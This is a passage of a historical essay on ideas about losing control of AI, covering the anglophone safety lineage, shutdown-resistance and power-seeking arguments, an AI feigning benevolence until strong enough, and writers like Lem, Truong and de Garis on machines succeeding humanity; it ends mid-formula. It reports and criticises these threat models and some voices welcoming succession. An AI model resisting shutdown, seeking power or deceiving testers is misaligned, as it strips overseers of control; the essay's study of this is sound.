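# Thinking about loss of control over AI outside the English-speaking safety community before 2018

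## What counts as outside the English-speaking safety community

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, or the society that depends on it. The best-known writing about it comes from an English-language network that formed on mailing lists in the 1990s, gained institutes in California and Oxford in the 2000s, and by 2017 had made AI risk a research field. In the 2000s and 2010s, writers and officials in France, Germany, Poland, Russia, Japan, China and the institutions of the European Union also asked whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Most did not belong to the network. Some had read its books, some had only seen the headlines, and others came to the question from law, sociology, evolutionary theory or the philosophy of mind.

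Telling these groups apart requires some knowledge of who belonged to the network (the *anglophone lineage* for short), what they argued, and how their argument reached people outside it.

### People and institutes up to 2017

Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human life and improve human abilities. In the 1990s a libertarian branch of the movement, the Extropians, ran a mailing list whose members included the Swedish philosophy student Nick Bostrom, the self-taught American writer on AI Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the economist Robin Hanson.

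Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the institute describes its early work as safety research and field building. But Burden and colleagues (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself and turned to studying the dangers later, at a date they could not establish.

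Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The money was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology entrepreneur James Martin, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian.

The two institutes shared people and readers. Yudkowsky's institute, where he was a fellow, published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which he and Hanson, a research associate of Bostrom's institute, disagreed about how fast a machine could improve itself. *Timeline of AI safety* names two key early funders, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure and maximise how much good a donation does, became involved through people such as the philosopher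 Toby Ord, one of its founders and a senior researcher under Bostrom. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast part of the worry as research problems in machine learning, such as side effects and reward hacking (a system scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the whole line of work back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

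*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper by opponents of the network, gives one of the more useful descriptions of it. The paper adopts the term "epistemic community", which Ahmed and colleagues applied to AI safety in 2023. The term describes researchers who share commitments and methods and have overlapping sources of funding. A reader can accept this description without accepting the paper's further claim that the community has deep ties to eugenics.

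Most academic AI researchers avoided the subject. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising. Researchers who had lived through them preferred rigorous results to predictions.

### The core argument

Between about 2000 and 2014, the lineage developed an argument with four premises. Writers abroad often took up or attacked only one of them.

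*Machines may surpass people.* A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one could exist, since evolution did not optimise humans for intelligence. Humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and quite possibly the dumbest that could. They did not know when human-level AI would come and asked only that safety planning allow for it coming fairly soon.

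In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may have no room for complicated goals, or a mind that badly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible. It implies that a clever enough machine need not become wise, but it does not predict which goals engineers will actually produce.

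*Most goals reward gaining power and resisting shutdown.* The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot that chooses whatever action leads to the most chess. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so the robot gives a very low score to any action that lets people switch it off. More computing power means better chess, so it gives a high score to acquiring computers. Nobody has to program in ambition or a fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines such "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

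Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence. He argued that staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and collecting resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. His qualifications matter more than most retellings suggest. An agent that faces rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, and Bostrom conceded that nobody fully understood the strategic considerations in such cases. The premise is strongest for a single machine with no serious competitor.

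Burden and colleagues also borrow a good objection to the word "most" from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because engineers do not pick designs at random. Likewise, the fact that most possible goals would make a machine dangerous is little evidence about which goals developers will select. This objection supports optimism only if developers see bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it in time. Burden and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, since a system's ability to hide its aims could improve suddenly.

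*People must therefore solve control in advance.* Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on why it is hard to build an off switch into a machine that maximises a score. If shutdown scores too low, the machine can score higher by preventing it. If shutdown scores too high, the machine can score higher by behaving so badly that its overseers press the button. If the designers try to make it exactly indifferent to shutdown, it can score higher by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop, so good behaviour during testing would prove little.

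Yudkowsky's institute proposed a technical remedy. It wanted to design what it called Friendly AI, a system with benevolent motives that stay stable while it rewrites itself. The 2010 statement mentions global regulation but sets it aside, on the grounds that the benefits of AI and the competition for them would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The institute saw the danger in a machine's goals, placed responsibility on the machine's designers, and proposed research as the remedy. This combination of danger, responsibility and remedy is a text's *framing*. A writer in Warsaw or Tokyo could share the worry about losing control but disagree with all three parts of this framing.

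### The intelligence explosion and accelerating returns

The demand for a solution in advance is based partly on how quickly AI could improve. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

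*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the usual mathematics. It models the capability of AI, A, as growing at a rate that depends on its present level: dA/dt = kA^r. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth, which gives an ordinary exponential curve. With r above 1, A approaches infinity at a finite date. For example, with r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, A = 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, a word futurists use more loosely for a predicted point at which technical change becomes too fast to foresee.

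*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky for why growth would be explosive, and traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, so the number of doublings within that time has no limit.

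That conclusion depends entirely on the intervals shrinking towards zero. Ord shows that if the time needed to build each new system has a fixed minimum, capability can still rise extremely fast but cannot become infinite by a set date. He also doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. The open question is how far the process gets before something stops it.

In 2014 and 2015 several people gave reasons to doubt that a feedback loop of AI improving AI would go very far. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collects three. Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that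 problems may become exponentially harder, which would limit machines as it limits people. AI researchers as a group have been undecided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when surveys asked them how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly right, the median answer was 41–60 per cent in 2016 and again in later rounds. Part of the feedback loop has since become ordinary practice. Ord notes that AI already helps to write the code of new AI systems.

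Readers outside the English-speaking world often first met a different idea, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to build the next. In his account, a particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and the overall curve continues. His main evidence was the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought, for 49 machines across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

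Kurzweil held that the general rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. Smooth doubling gives nearly 15,000, so his figure is somewhat generous even on his own assumptions. The choice of data is a larger weakness. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey that Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, cites a 2006 critique in which Theodore Modis found the case short on scientific rigour. Hutter reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI researcher working in Switzerland, warned about selective data.

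Many writers conflated Good's idea with Kurzweil's. Good's argument relied on a machine that can do AI research, whereas Kurzweil's relied on a trend, from which he later derived a date, 2045. They also differed on control. Kurzweil wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", but this did not trouble him much because he expected people to merge with their machines. Yudkowsky and colleagues treated AI mainly as a problem of software insight that faster hardware would not solve by itself. An author abroad who criticizes Kurzweil therefore knows the English-language forecast of a singularity, but may never have come across the argument about off switches and goals.

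### The publicity of 2014 and 2015

Until 2014 all this had a small audience. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which put the four premises into one book and became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. In October 2014 Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Brundage reports that Musk gave $10 million for safety research, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

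Hawking's sentence was easy to translate, and newspapers in many countries printed it. The Berlin publisher Suhrkamp brought out a German edition of Bostrom's book in 2014, and a French edition followed in 2017. But most people encountered only a simplified version of the argument. Brundage complained that opinion pieces "debunked" Musk and Gates by listing the limits of existing AI, whereas Bostrom had claimed that the control problem is hard enough to need work decades in advance. A foreign critic who answered the newspaper version may have been responding to a claim that nobody in the safety community had made.

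The publicity also makes later texts less reliable evidence of who thought of what. Before December 2014, a French sociologist or a Japanese official had to go looking for the idea that machines might escape control. Afterwards, they could come across it in a newspaper, and they were unlikely to cite the newspaper as their source.

### Three tests

Nationality is a poor guide to who was outside the English-speaking safety community. Bostrom and Sandberg are Swedish and Tallinn is Estonian, but all three helped shape that community. Three other tests work better.

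A text counts as outside by the *language* test if it first appeared in a language other than English. It counts as outside by the *institution* test if the body that employed the author or commissioned the work neither belonged to the lineage nor depended on its donors. It counts as outside by the *sources* test if the author's reason for fearing a loss of control does not come from the lineage's writings. One way to apply the sources test is to remove every reference to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and their circle, and see whether the text still contains a reason to worry. References to Good, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics or Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* can stay because they all predate the network.

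The language test wrongly excludes some work and wrongly includes other work. English is the working language of computer science, so a researcher in Munich or Kyoto may publish only in English. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), which Yudkowsky wrote in California as an introduction to the danger, is available in Korean on his institute's website. The institution test is unclear wherever grants and visiting posts are involved. The sources test comes closest to the real question, but it depends on footnotes, and authors omit some of their influences and cite other work only out of politeness.

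Four people show how the results can pull apart.

| | Language | Institution | Sources on AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Bostrom | English | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | His own work and that of his circle |
| Olle Häggström | Swedish and English | Chalmers University of Technology, Gothenburg | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson |
| Marcus Hutter | English | Australian National University; ETH Zürich | Good, Solomonoff, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Chalmers |
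| Roman Yampolskiy | English | University of Louisville, Kentucky | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro |

Bostrom is a hard case only if nationality counts. He took his first degree in Gothenburg, under the name Niklas Boström, but he is inside the community by every other test. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist from Latvia, is a similar case. His work was tied to the lineage, although his university, Louisville, had no special tie to it. He and Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher associated with Yudkowsky's institute, wrote a long survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk that starts from the lineage's own argument.

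Häggström, a mathematician, is harder to classify. Much of his work counts as outside the community by language and institution, since he discussed AI risk in Swedish on his blog and worked at an ordinary technical university. But he also wrote about it in English in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), his account of the danger follows Bostrom and Yudkowsky closely, and in 2017 he and Sandberg organised a visitors' programme on existential risk in Gothenburg. He was an able and critical interpreter of their ideas for Swedish readers rather than part of a separate Swedish tradition. The Russian writer Alexei Turchin is hard to classify for a similar reason, because his books drew on the same English literature.

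The sources test becomes less reliable with Hutter, a German who worked in Canberra and Zürich. He had his own mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent, AIXI, before most of the lineage's main texts existed. His 2012 paper takes its question from the English-language debate, and in it he agrees explicitly with essentially everything in a 2010 article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. But he develops the question in his own way, first by separating a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If everything in a simulated world runs a million times faster, its inhabitants notice nothing, while people outside see a blur that they soon cannot follow, and it is unclear that intelligence has exploded for anyone. He then separates growth inwards, where a fixed lump of matter becomes ever better computers, from growth outwards, where ever more matter becomes computers.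 Only growth outwards directly threatens the people outside, who would be competing for resources with something cleverer and would probably have to flee. Hutter also influenced the English-speaking community through Jan Leike, who took his doctorate under him and later worked at Bostrom's institute.

So the sources test has to apply to parts of a text as well as to the whole. Work is *independent* if its concern about AI arose without relying on the anglophone lineage, and *imported* if the concern came from that lineage through translation, citation or press coverage. Häggström's writing on AI risk is imported, and so is Hutter's question, although Hutter's analysis is largely his own. Similarly, the alarm in a parliamentary report can come from Hawking while the remedy comes from national liability law.

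When the tests disagree, sources count most, because an author's language and employer don't show where the idea came from. If a text cites none of the lineage, its date also matters. A text from before December 2014 can then reasonably be considered independent, though not with certainty, because Kurzweil's books and computer scientist Bill Joy's alarmed 2000 essay in *Wired* were already in circulation. For a text from 2016, missing citations are much weaker evidence of independence. An earlier work in which the same author gives the same reason for concern is better evidence.

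## Machines as humanity's successors

Succession is the view that intelligent machines will replace humanity as the next stage of evolution. People who hold it expect humans to lose control even if every machine works as intended, because people keep building, buying and connecting whatever works best. Three writers outside the main network developed the idea at length: the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem, the French AI specialist Jean-Michel Truong, and Hugo de Garis, an Australian who built "artificial brains" in Japan, Belgium and China.

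The idea that machines could succeed humanity dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding. *Artificial intelligence and humans* (Sergeev and Sergeeva, 2023), a Kazan survey of science fiction, names his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as one of the first works to raise the possibility of a machine revolt. Valery Bryusov wrote a Russian version in 1908. An author could therefore have reached the idea of succession from Darwin and Butler alone.

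### Lem: the regulator and the mind that leaves

Lem published *Summa Technologiae* in Kraków in 1964. He drew on cybernetics, the post-war science of control and feedback in animals and machines, and especially on the work of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby. In the book, he compares biological evolution with technological evolution and asks whether people steer technology or technology steers people.

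Lem's case for handing decisions to machines starts from a shortage of scientists. Science was growing exponentially and needed ever more scientists, but their number cannot outgrow the population. A civilisation that reaches this ceiling must either leave a growing share of questions unanswered or build "intelligence amplifiers". Some of these machines could regulate an economy or a whole society. Lem treated such a regulator as a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not the steps in between.

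He called rule by such machines electrocracy, and thought it could be dangerous even if the machines never rebelled. Suppose people ask the regulator to keep society in balance, and the easiest way to do so is a measure they would refuse if they understood it. The regulator could take that measure and still fulfill its task, and nobody could inspect its reasoning to find out. People might still be able to switch it off, but they would then have to go without decisions that no official still knows how to make. This fits the second part of the definition of loss of control, in which people lose control over a society that depends on a machine. It also resembles the later English-language worry about badly specified goals. Both ideas go back to cybernetics, since Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want.

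*Golem XIV*, which Lem published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, is a set of fictional lectures by a supercomputer. The Pentagon commissions the machine, whose name includes the words "Ethically Stabilized". In Sergeev and Sergeeva's summary, the computer is useless for military strategy and has no interest in applied science or power. It stands far above human affairs, occasionally takes an interest in interdisciplinary scholars, and disappears one night.

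In its lectures, Golem argues that humans were never evolution's goal. Organisms exist to pass on a code, and intelligence was a by-product that helped the code survive. Golem says people will eventually have to choose between staying human, which means accepting a limit on intelligence, and giving up being human so that intelligence can keep growing. Golem itself keeps growing until it can no longer talk to anyone less intelligent.

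In Lem's account, a mind can outgrow its makers' purposes without taking their place, whereas the other succession writers treat the two as the same. Golem's indifference to power is the weak point in this account, because Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would try to acquire resources applies to any mind that wants to keep growing. Lem made Golem a philosopher, but he gives no reason to expect that engineers would build a machine like it.

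Lem's work is independent of the English-speaking safety community in language, institution and sources. He wrote in Polish, and his main books on the subject came out before that community existed.

### Truong: a successor that nobody intends

Jean-Michel Truong was born in Alsace in 1950, according to *Jean-Michel Truong*, his entry in the Author Wars book database. He helped found Cognitech, a French company that sold expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and co-wrote a textbook on them in 1986. In *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, a study of French writing about what might come after humanity, Lambert (2009) calls him the only scientist in a group of novelists that includes Michel Houellebecq and Maurice Dantec.

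Truong first set out the idea in a novel, *Le Successeur de pierre*, whose title can mean both "Peter's successor" (the Pope) and "the successor made of stone". *Totalement inhumaine* (2001) makes the same case as an essay. It defines the Successor as a new form of life that could take over from humans as the "dwelling" (*habitacle*) of consciousness. The Successor emerges from the network as more and more processors and memories become more closely connected, and is not a robot or any single program.

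The mechanism is Darwinian. Programs vary because programmers keep changing them, and the programs people copy most become the starting point for the next round. Software therefore has the variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction that natural selection requires, and like genes, it can evolve without having desires. The selection happens through markets, where a company that automates a task more cheaply takes customers from one that does not, then spends part of the profit on more machines and better connections. Everyone involved has an ordinary goal, such as a lower bill or a promotion. They can help to build a successor to humanity without wanting one, and most of them will never have heard of the idea.

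Resistance fails for the same reason. The Successor has no headquarters to attack or inventor to persuade. A company that refuses to automate loses its market to one that agrees, and a country that refuses falls behind its neighbours, so the process continues without them. The people with enough power to stop it are also those who profit most from it. Truong concluded that humanity would keep sustaining its own replacement. Lambert describes the end of the book as a moment of "anti-humanist pessimism", in which humanity disintegrates and a cosmic apocalypse follows.

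Truong's debt to American writers is less clear than Lambert suggests. Lambert presents the Successor as Truong's name for the singularity of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, and regards the whole posthuman theme as North American in origin. But the Kurzweil book that Lambert cites came out in 2005, four years after Truong's essay, and Author Wars gives the legal deposit of his novel *Le successeur de pierre* as April 1999, a year before Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*. The two ideas also differ, since the singularity is a point in time, usually read off a curve, and the Successor is a kind of organism with a mechanism behind it.

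Truong may well have known Vinge's 1993 essay or *Mind Children* (1988), in which the American roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machines as humanity's heirs. But Truong's argument doesn't depend on either, since its only premises are Darwin's theory, a network and competition. His work therefore counts as independent, though with somewhat less certainty than Lem's.

Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, criticizes Vinge's move from novel to essay, and the criticism also applies to Truong's. In a 1986 novel, Vinge had characters offer rival explanations of why humanity had vanished. His 1993 essay then presented one of these explanations as if science had established it. A novelist only has to make the Successor conceivable, but an essayist who predicts it has to show that selection would produce it and that nothing else would prevent it.

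### De Garis: a war over whether to build it

De Garis took his doctorate in Brussels and spent most of the 1990s at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. There he worked on the CAM-Brain Machine, special hardware on which neural networks evolved by trial and selection instead of being designed. He hoped to use it to control a robot kitten. This work shaped his view that nobody could guarantee that an evolved mind far above the human level would treat people well, because an engineer who evolves a circuit can measure what it does but may not understand how it works.

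*The Artilect War* (2005) is about the politics of that uncertainty. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine that might be trillions of times more capable than a person. De Garis expected the question of whether to build artilects to dominate twenty-first-century politics and divide humanity into two camps. Cosmists want to build them and regard doing so as humanity's destiny, almost as a religion. Terrans want to forbid it because they won't accept even a small chance that artilects would exterminate humanity. De Garis did not think people could escape the choice by merging with machines, because the artificial part of such a cyborg would soon outperform the human part so greatly that Terrans would see only an artilect in disguise.

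De Garis thought the disagreement would end in war. Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose. Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. He called this a "gigadeath" war, one that would kill billions. He himself leaned towards the Cosmists, with misgivings.

The figure comes from extending a graph of deaths in major wars since the early nineteenth century, and this extrapolation is the weakest part of the book. If the Napoleonic Wars killed roughly 5 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 60 million, then continuing the exponential growth from 1815 to 1945 out to 2080 gives about 800 million deaths. If the line starts in 1918 instead, deaths triple every 27 years and the total for 2080 is more than 14 billion, which exceeds any likely world population. The method can produce almost any number, and it leaves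 out the decades after 1945, when no war came near the earlier totals. Still, a war between well-armed states over a technology that each side considers a matter of survival could be extremely destructive.

De Garis is a difficult case for the three tests. He fails the language test because he wrote the book in English and published it with a Californian publisher. His institutions are mixed, since he worked at Japan's ATR and then at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, but was teaching at Utah State University by 2005. He moved to China after the book, joining Wuhan University in 2006 and later Xiamen University, where he ran an artificial-brain laboratory until he retired around 2010. China therefore cannot have been the source of his argument, although it gave him a place to repeat it. In Xiamen he worked with Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who had held a post at Yudkowsky's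 institute.

Judging by his sources, his concern arose independently of the English-speaking safety community, although he wrote in English and later knew some of its members. In 1990, before that community existed, he published an article in the Belgian journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* about the moral dilemmas of the "ultra intelligent machine", a phrase from I. J. Good.

### Does the argument hold?

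Lem keeps his distance from parts of it, but the case for succession that Truong and de Garis share comes down to four premises:

1. Machines vary, and people copy the ones that work best.
2. This selection favours machines that depend less and less on humans.
3. No person, company or state can stop the process.
4. The outcome is the next stage of evolution, and people should accept it or even welcome it.

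The first is true but explains little by itself, since it applies equally to bicycles. The argument depends mostly on the second. At present, a machine's reproductive success is the number of copies people choose to make, so selection favors whatever people want. Breeding of this kind has often made organisms more dependent on humans. Maize, for example, can no longer scatter its own seed after thousands of years of selection by farmers.

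But machines depend on people both as workers and as customers. Competition clearly rewards machines that need less human labour, because labour costs money, but it doesn't reward machines that need no customers, at least while people do the buying. The second premise is therefore true of machines' need for workers but doubtful for their need for customers.

The doubtful part becomes more plausible if companies run by AI buy mainly from one another, or if governments can raise revenue and armies without their citizens. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's participation, and that the pressure to serve them would weaken as AI took over the work. They reached something close to Truong's mechanism from inside the AI safety field, 24 years after his essay, but treated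 it as a danger to prevent rather than a destiny.

A steady advantage is not enough to make succession by machines inevitable. If one of two equally large groups of companies keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other does not and grows by 5, the second will be about ten times as large as the first after 120 years. This is a simplified version of Truong's argument, and it shows how a small difference can settle the outcome without any single dramatic decision. But selection determines only which companies spread under a given set of rules, not what the rules are. A tax or liability rule that lowered the second group's annual growth by 3 percentage points would give the first group the advantage, and the same arithmetic would then favour human control.

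Truong could reply that states compete too, so any state that imposes such a rule will suffer for it. This is his best reply, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. His first novel, *Reproduction interdite* (1989), imagined an industry of human clones. Many governments later banned reproductive cloning, and no such industry appeared. This shows that states can forbid a technology, but not that they could forbid AI, which offers a country a military or economic lead that cloning does not. The third premise is therefore a prediction that international agreement will fail. It may be right, but evolutionary theory cannot establish a prediction about diplomacy. De Garis's own book counts against the stronger claim that artilects are inevitable, since it allows that the Terrans could win the war.

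A different objection to inevitability does not apply to Truong's argument. Kyrou quotes the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who wrote in 2017 that the person who sets up a learning algorithm chooses what it optimises, and the machine cannot change that choice. Ganascia was distinguishing a machine that acts without human intervention from one that gives itself its own law. His point counts against stories in which a program starts choosing its own goals. Truong's Successor does not have to do this, because competition among owners would decide which machines multiply even if every machine in the network pursued exactly the goal its owner chose.

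As for the fourth premise, evolution branches rather than advancing in stages, and bacteria are as much a product of the last few billion years as people are. "Next" could just mean "later", but "stage" suggests that each one is higher than the last. Dantec's novel *Babylon Babies*, which Lambert quotes, uses the phrase with capital letters for what "comes just after man". Lambert also reports the historian of science Dominique Lecourt's argument that people who dread the posthuman and people who preach it share a religious inheritance, in which technology is meant to save humanity. That would explain the tone of both Truong and de Garis without showing that they were wrong about the mechanism.

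Truong's definition of the Successor as the new dwelling of consciousness makes a more specific assumption, that consciousness would survive the move to machines. But selecting for cheap and effective computation does not in itself select for experience. A network could outcompete people at every task and feel nothing, and if it replaced them, consciousness would end. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes such a world as a Disneyland without children, full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

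### Selection or design

The English-language network had its own account of evolutionary selection, but it received less attention than the argument about the goals of a single machine. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom warned that unrestrained competition might eliminate everything people value, and suggested that only a single authority able to coordinate the whole world could prevent this.

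Truong's argument implies that good design is not enough. Even if every engineer solved the control problem, so that each machine obeyed its owner and accepted shutdown, owners who used the off switch would often lose to owners who rarely did, and after a while hardly anyone would use it. But Truong has little to offer against the danger that worried Yudkowsky, a single badly designed system that improves so fast that it leaves no time for decades of market selection. The two accounts describe different ways of losing control. Research on machines' goals would therefore not address the competition Truong describes, nor would a treaty that slows competition make those goals safe.

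Writers who see machines as humanity's successors also shift responsibility away from the designers. De Garis spreads it over two political camps. Truong's theory leaves nobody to hold responsible, which is convenient for anyone who profits from the process.

### The argument over a worthy successor

In 2025 succession became a subject of debate among people who build AI. Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended it that September on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He gave four reasons to expect it: humanity has no unified government or point of view that could decide the matter, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power in the long run. Sutton concluded that AI or technologically enhanced people would succeed ordinary humans, and suggested that we could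 regard them as our offspring and be proud of them.

His first reason is the same as Truong's third premise and has the same weakness. Humanity has no single government, but states have still agreed to limit some weapons. Sutton was more careful about approval. He presented pride as an attitude people may choose, and acknowledged that they could choose horror instead. The comparison with offspring is less careful. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to take their home while they are still living in it.

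Dan Faggella, an American entrepreneur, set a stricter condition. He argued for building only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new forms of value. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. Requiring consciousness deals with the Disneyland problem in principle, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. The proposal also leaves out the consent of the people whom the successor would replace. Most of them have never heard of the proposal, and the successor's moral worth would not by itself give anyone the right to decide for them.

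In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit argued that such views are popular partly because they relieve psychological strain. People who work on AI and also believe that it may end humanity are under that strain, and a philosophy in which the ending is good eases it. The philosophy can therefore spread among them whether or not it is true. Kulveit in effect applied Truong's method to the doctrine of succession. An idea's convenience does not refute it, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than enthusiasm within the industry.

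Faggella's condition that a successor be worthy also undermines the older theory. If only some successors are worthy, people must be able to tell the two kinds apart and build only the worthy ones. Truong denied that anyone has this power. Anyone who claims that people have it has given up the idea that succession is inevitable and accepted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's premise that the outcome depends on what people decide to build.

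## Accelerating evolution and lists of extinction risks in Russia

Truong described how succession could happen but gave no date for it. In Russia, several scholars of what they called universal history thought they had found a timetable in the great turning points of life and society. By their account, these had come faster and faster over four billion years, and the series seemed to end in the early twenty-first century. Only some of these scholars connected this with AI. In the same years, a different circle in Moscow, made up of transhumanists and campaigners for longer life, compiled lists of the ways humanity could die out, including AI. The two circles had some readers in common, but the historians relied mostly on Soviet and Russian science, and the list-makers on Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

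### Panov's shrinking intervals

Universal history, usually called Big History in English, treats the cosmos, life and human society as one continuous process. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, came to it wanting to know how long it took for the first organisms to form chemically. He hoped to work this out from the pace of later developments.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 turning points. They begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and include the oxygen crisis, the Cambrian explosion, the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming, the fall of Rome and the steam engine. The last is the information revolution, which he dated to 1950. The intervals between them shrink by a roughly constant factor, so the dates approximately follow the formula

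t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

where n is the number of the turning point, counting the origin of life as 0. T is the length of the whole process, α is the factor by which the intervals shrink, and t* is the date on which the series converges. The best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

If T is 4 billion years, dividing by 2.67 puts the next turning point 1.5 billion years before 2004, exactly where Panov has the oxygen crisis. Dividing again gives 561 million years, close to his 570 million for the Cambrian explosion. After 18 divisions only 84 years remain, which puts the information revolution in 1920, thirty years early. The formula is less accurate in the middle of the list, where it dates farming to about 30,000 years ago, compared with 9,000 to 12,000 in Panov's sources. Panov fitted T as well, which cuts the largest errors to a factor of about two. Errors of that size are hardly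 visible on a graph that runs from 4 billion years down to 54.

The series converges for the same reason as Solomonoff's example of ever faster AI researchers. Panov's last interval, from 1830 to 1950, is 120 years. Dividing it repeatedly by 2.67 gives waits of 45, 17, 6 years and so on, an infinite series that adds up to only 72 years. Counted from 1950, this simplified calculation puts the limit in 2022, while the fit to the whole list puts it in 2004. Taken literally, both imply that infinitely many revolutions should already have happened.

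Panov called the formula a description of the data, not a theory, and said that it could not support serious predictions about the far future. He did, however, extend the series backwards. This suggested that life had taken 5 to 7 billion years to emerge from chemistry, which is longer than the Earth has existed, so he proposed that life began elsewhere in the Galaxy and drifted here. *Scaling Laws in Biological Evolution*, a conference abstract on Panov and other writers on acceleration, describes such estimates as "frankly on the borderline of science fiction".

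### Korotayev's re-analysis

Andrey Korotayev, a historian and sociologist in Moscow, seriously doubted these calculations when he first saw them. He disliked the selection of turning points and many of the dates. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) therefore compared Panov's list with 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled in Geneva and Kurzweil had used in a book. The two lists had no sources in common. Of the 30 works Panov consulted, 27 were in Russian or Russian translation, whereas Modis used only English ones. For long stretches, the lists include different events.

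Korotayev plotted a rate of change, y, which is 1 divided by the number of years until the next turning point. Both lists then fell close to a curve of the form

y = C/(t* − t)

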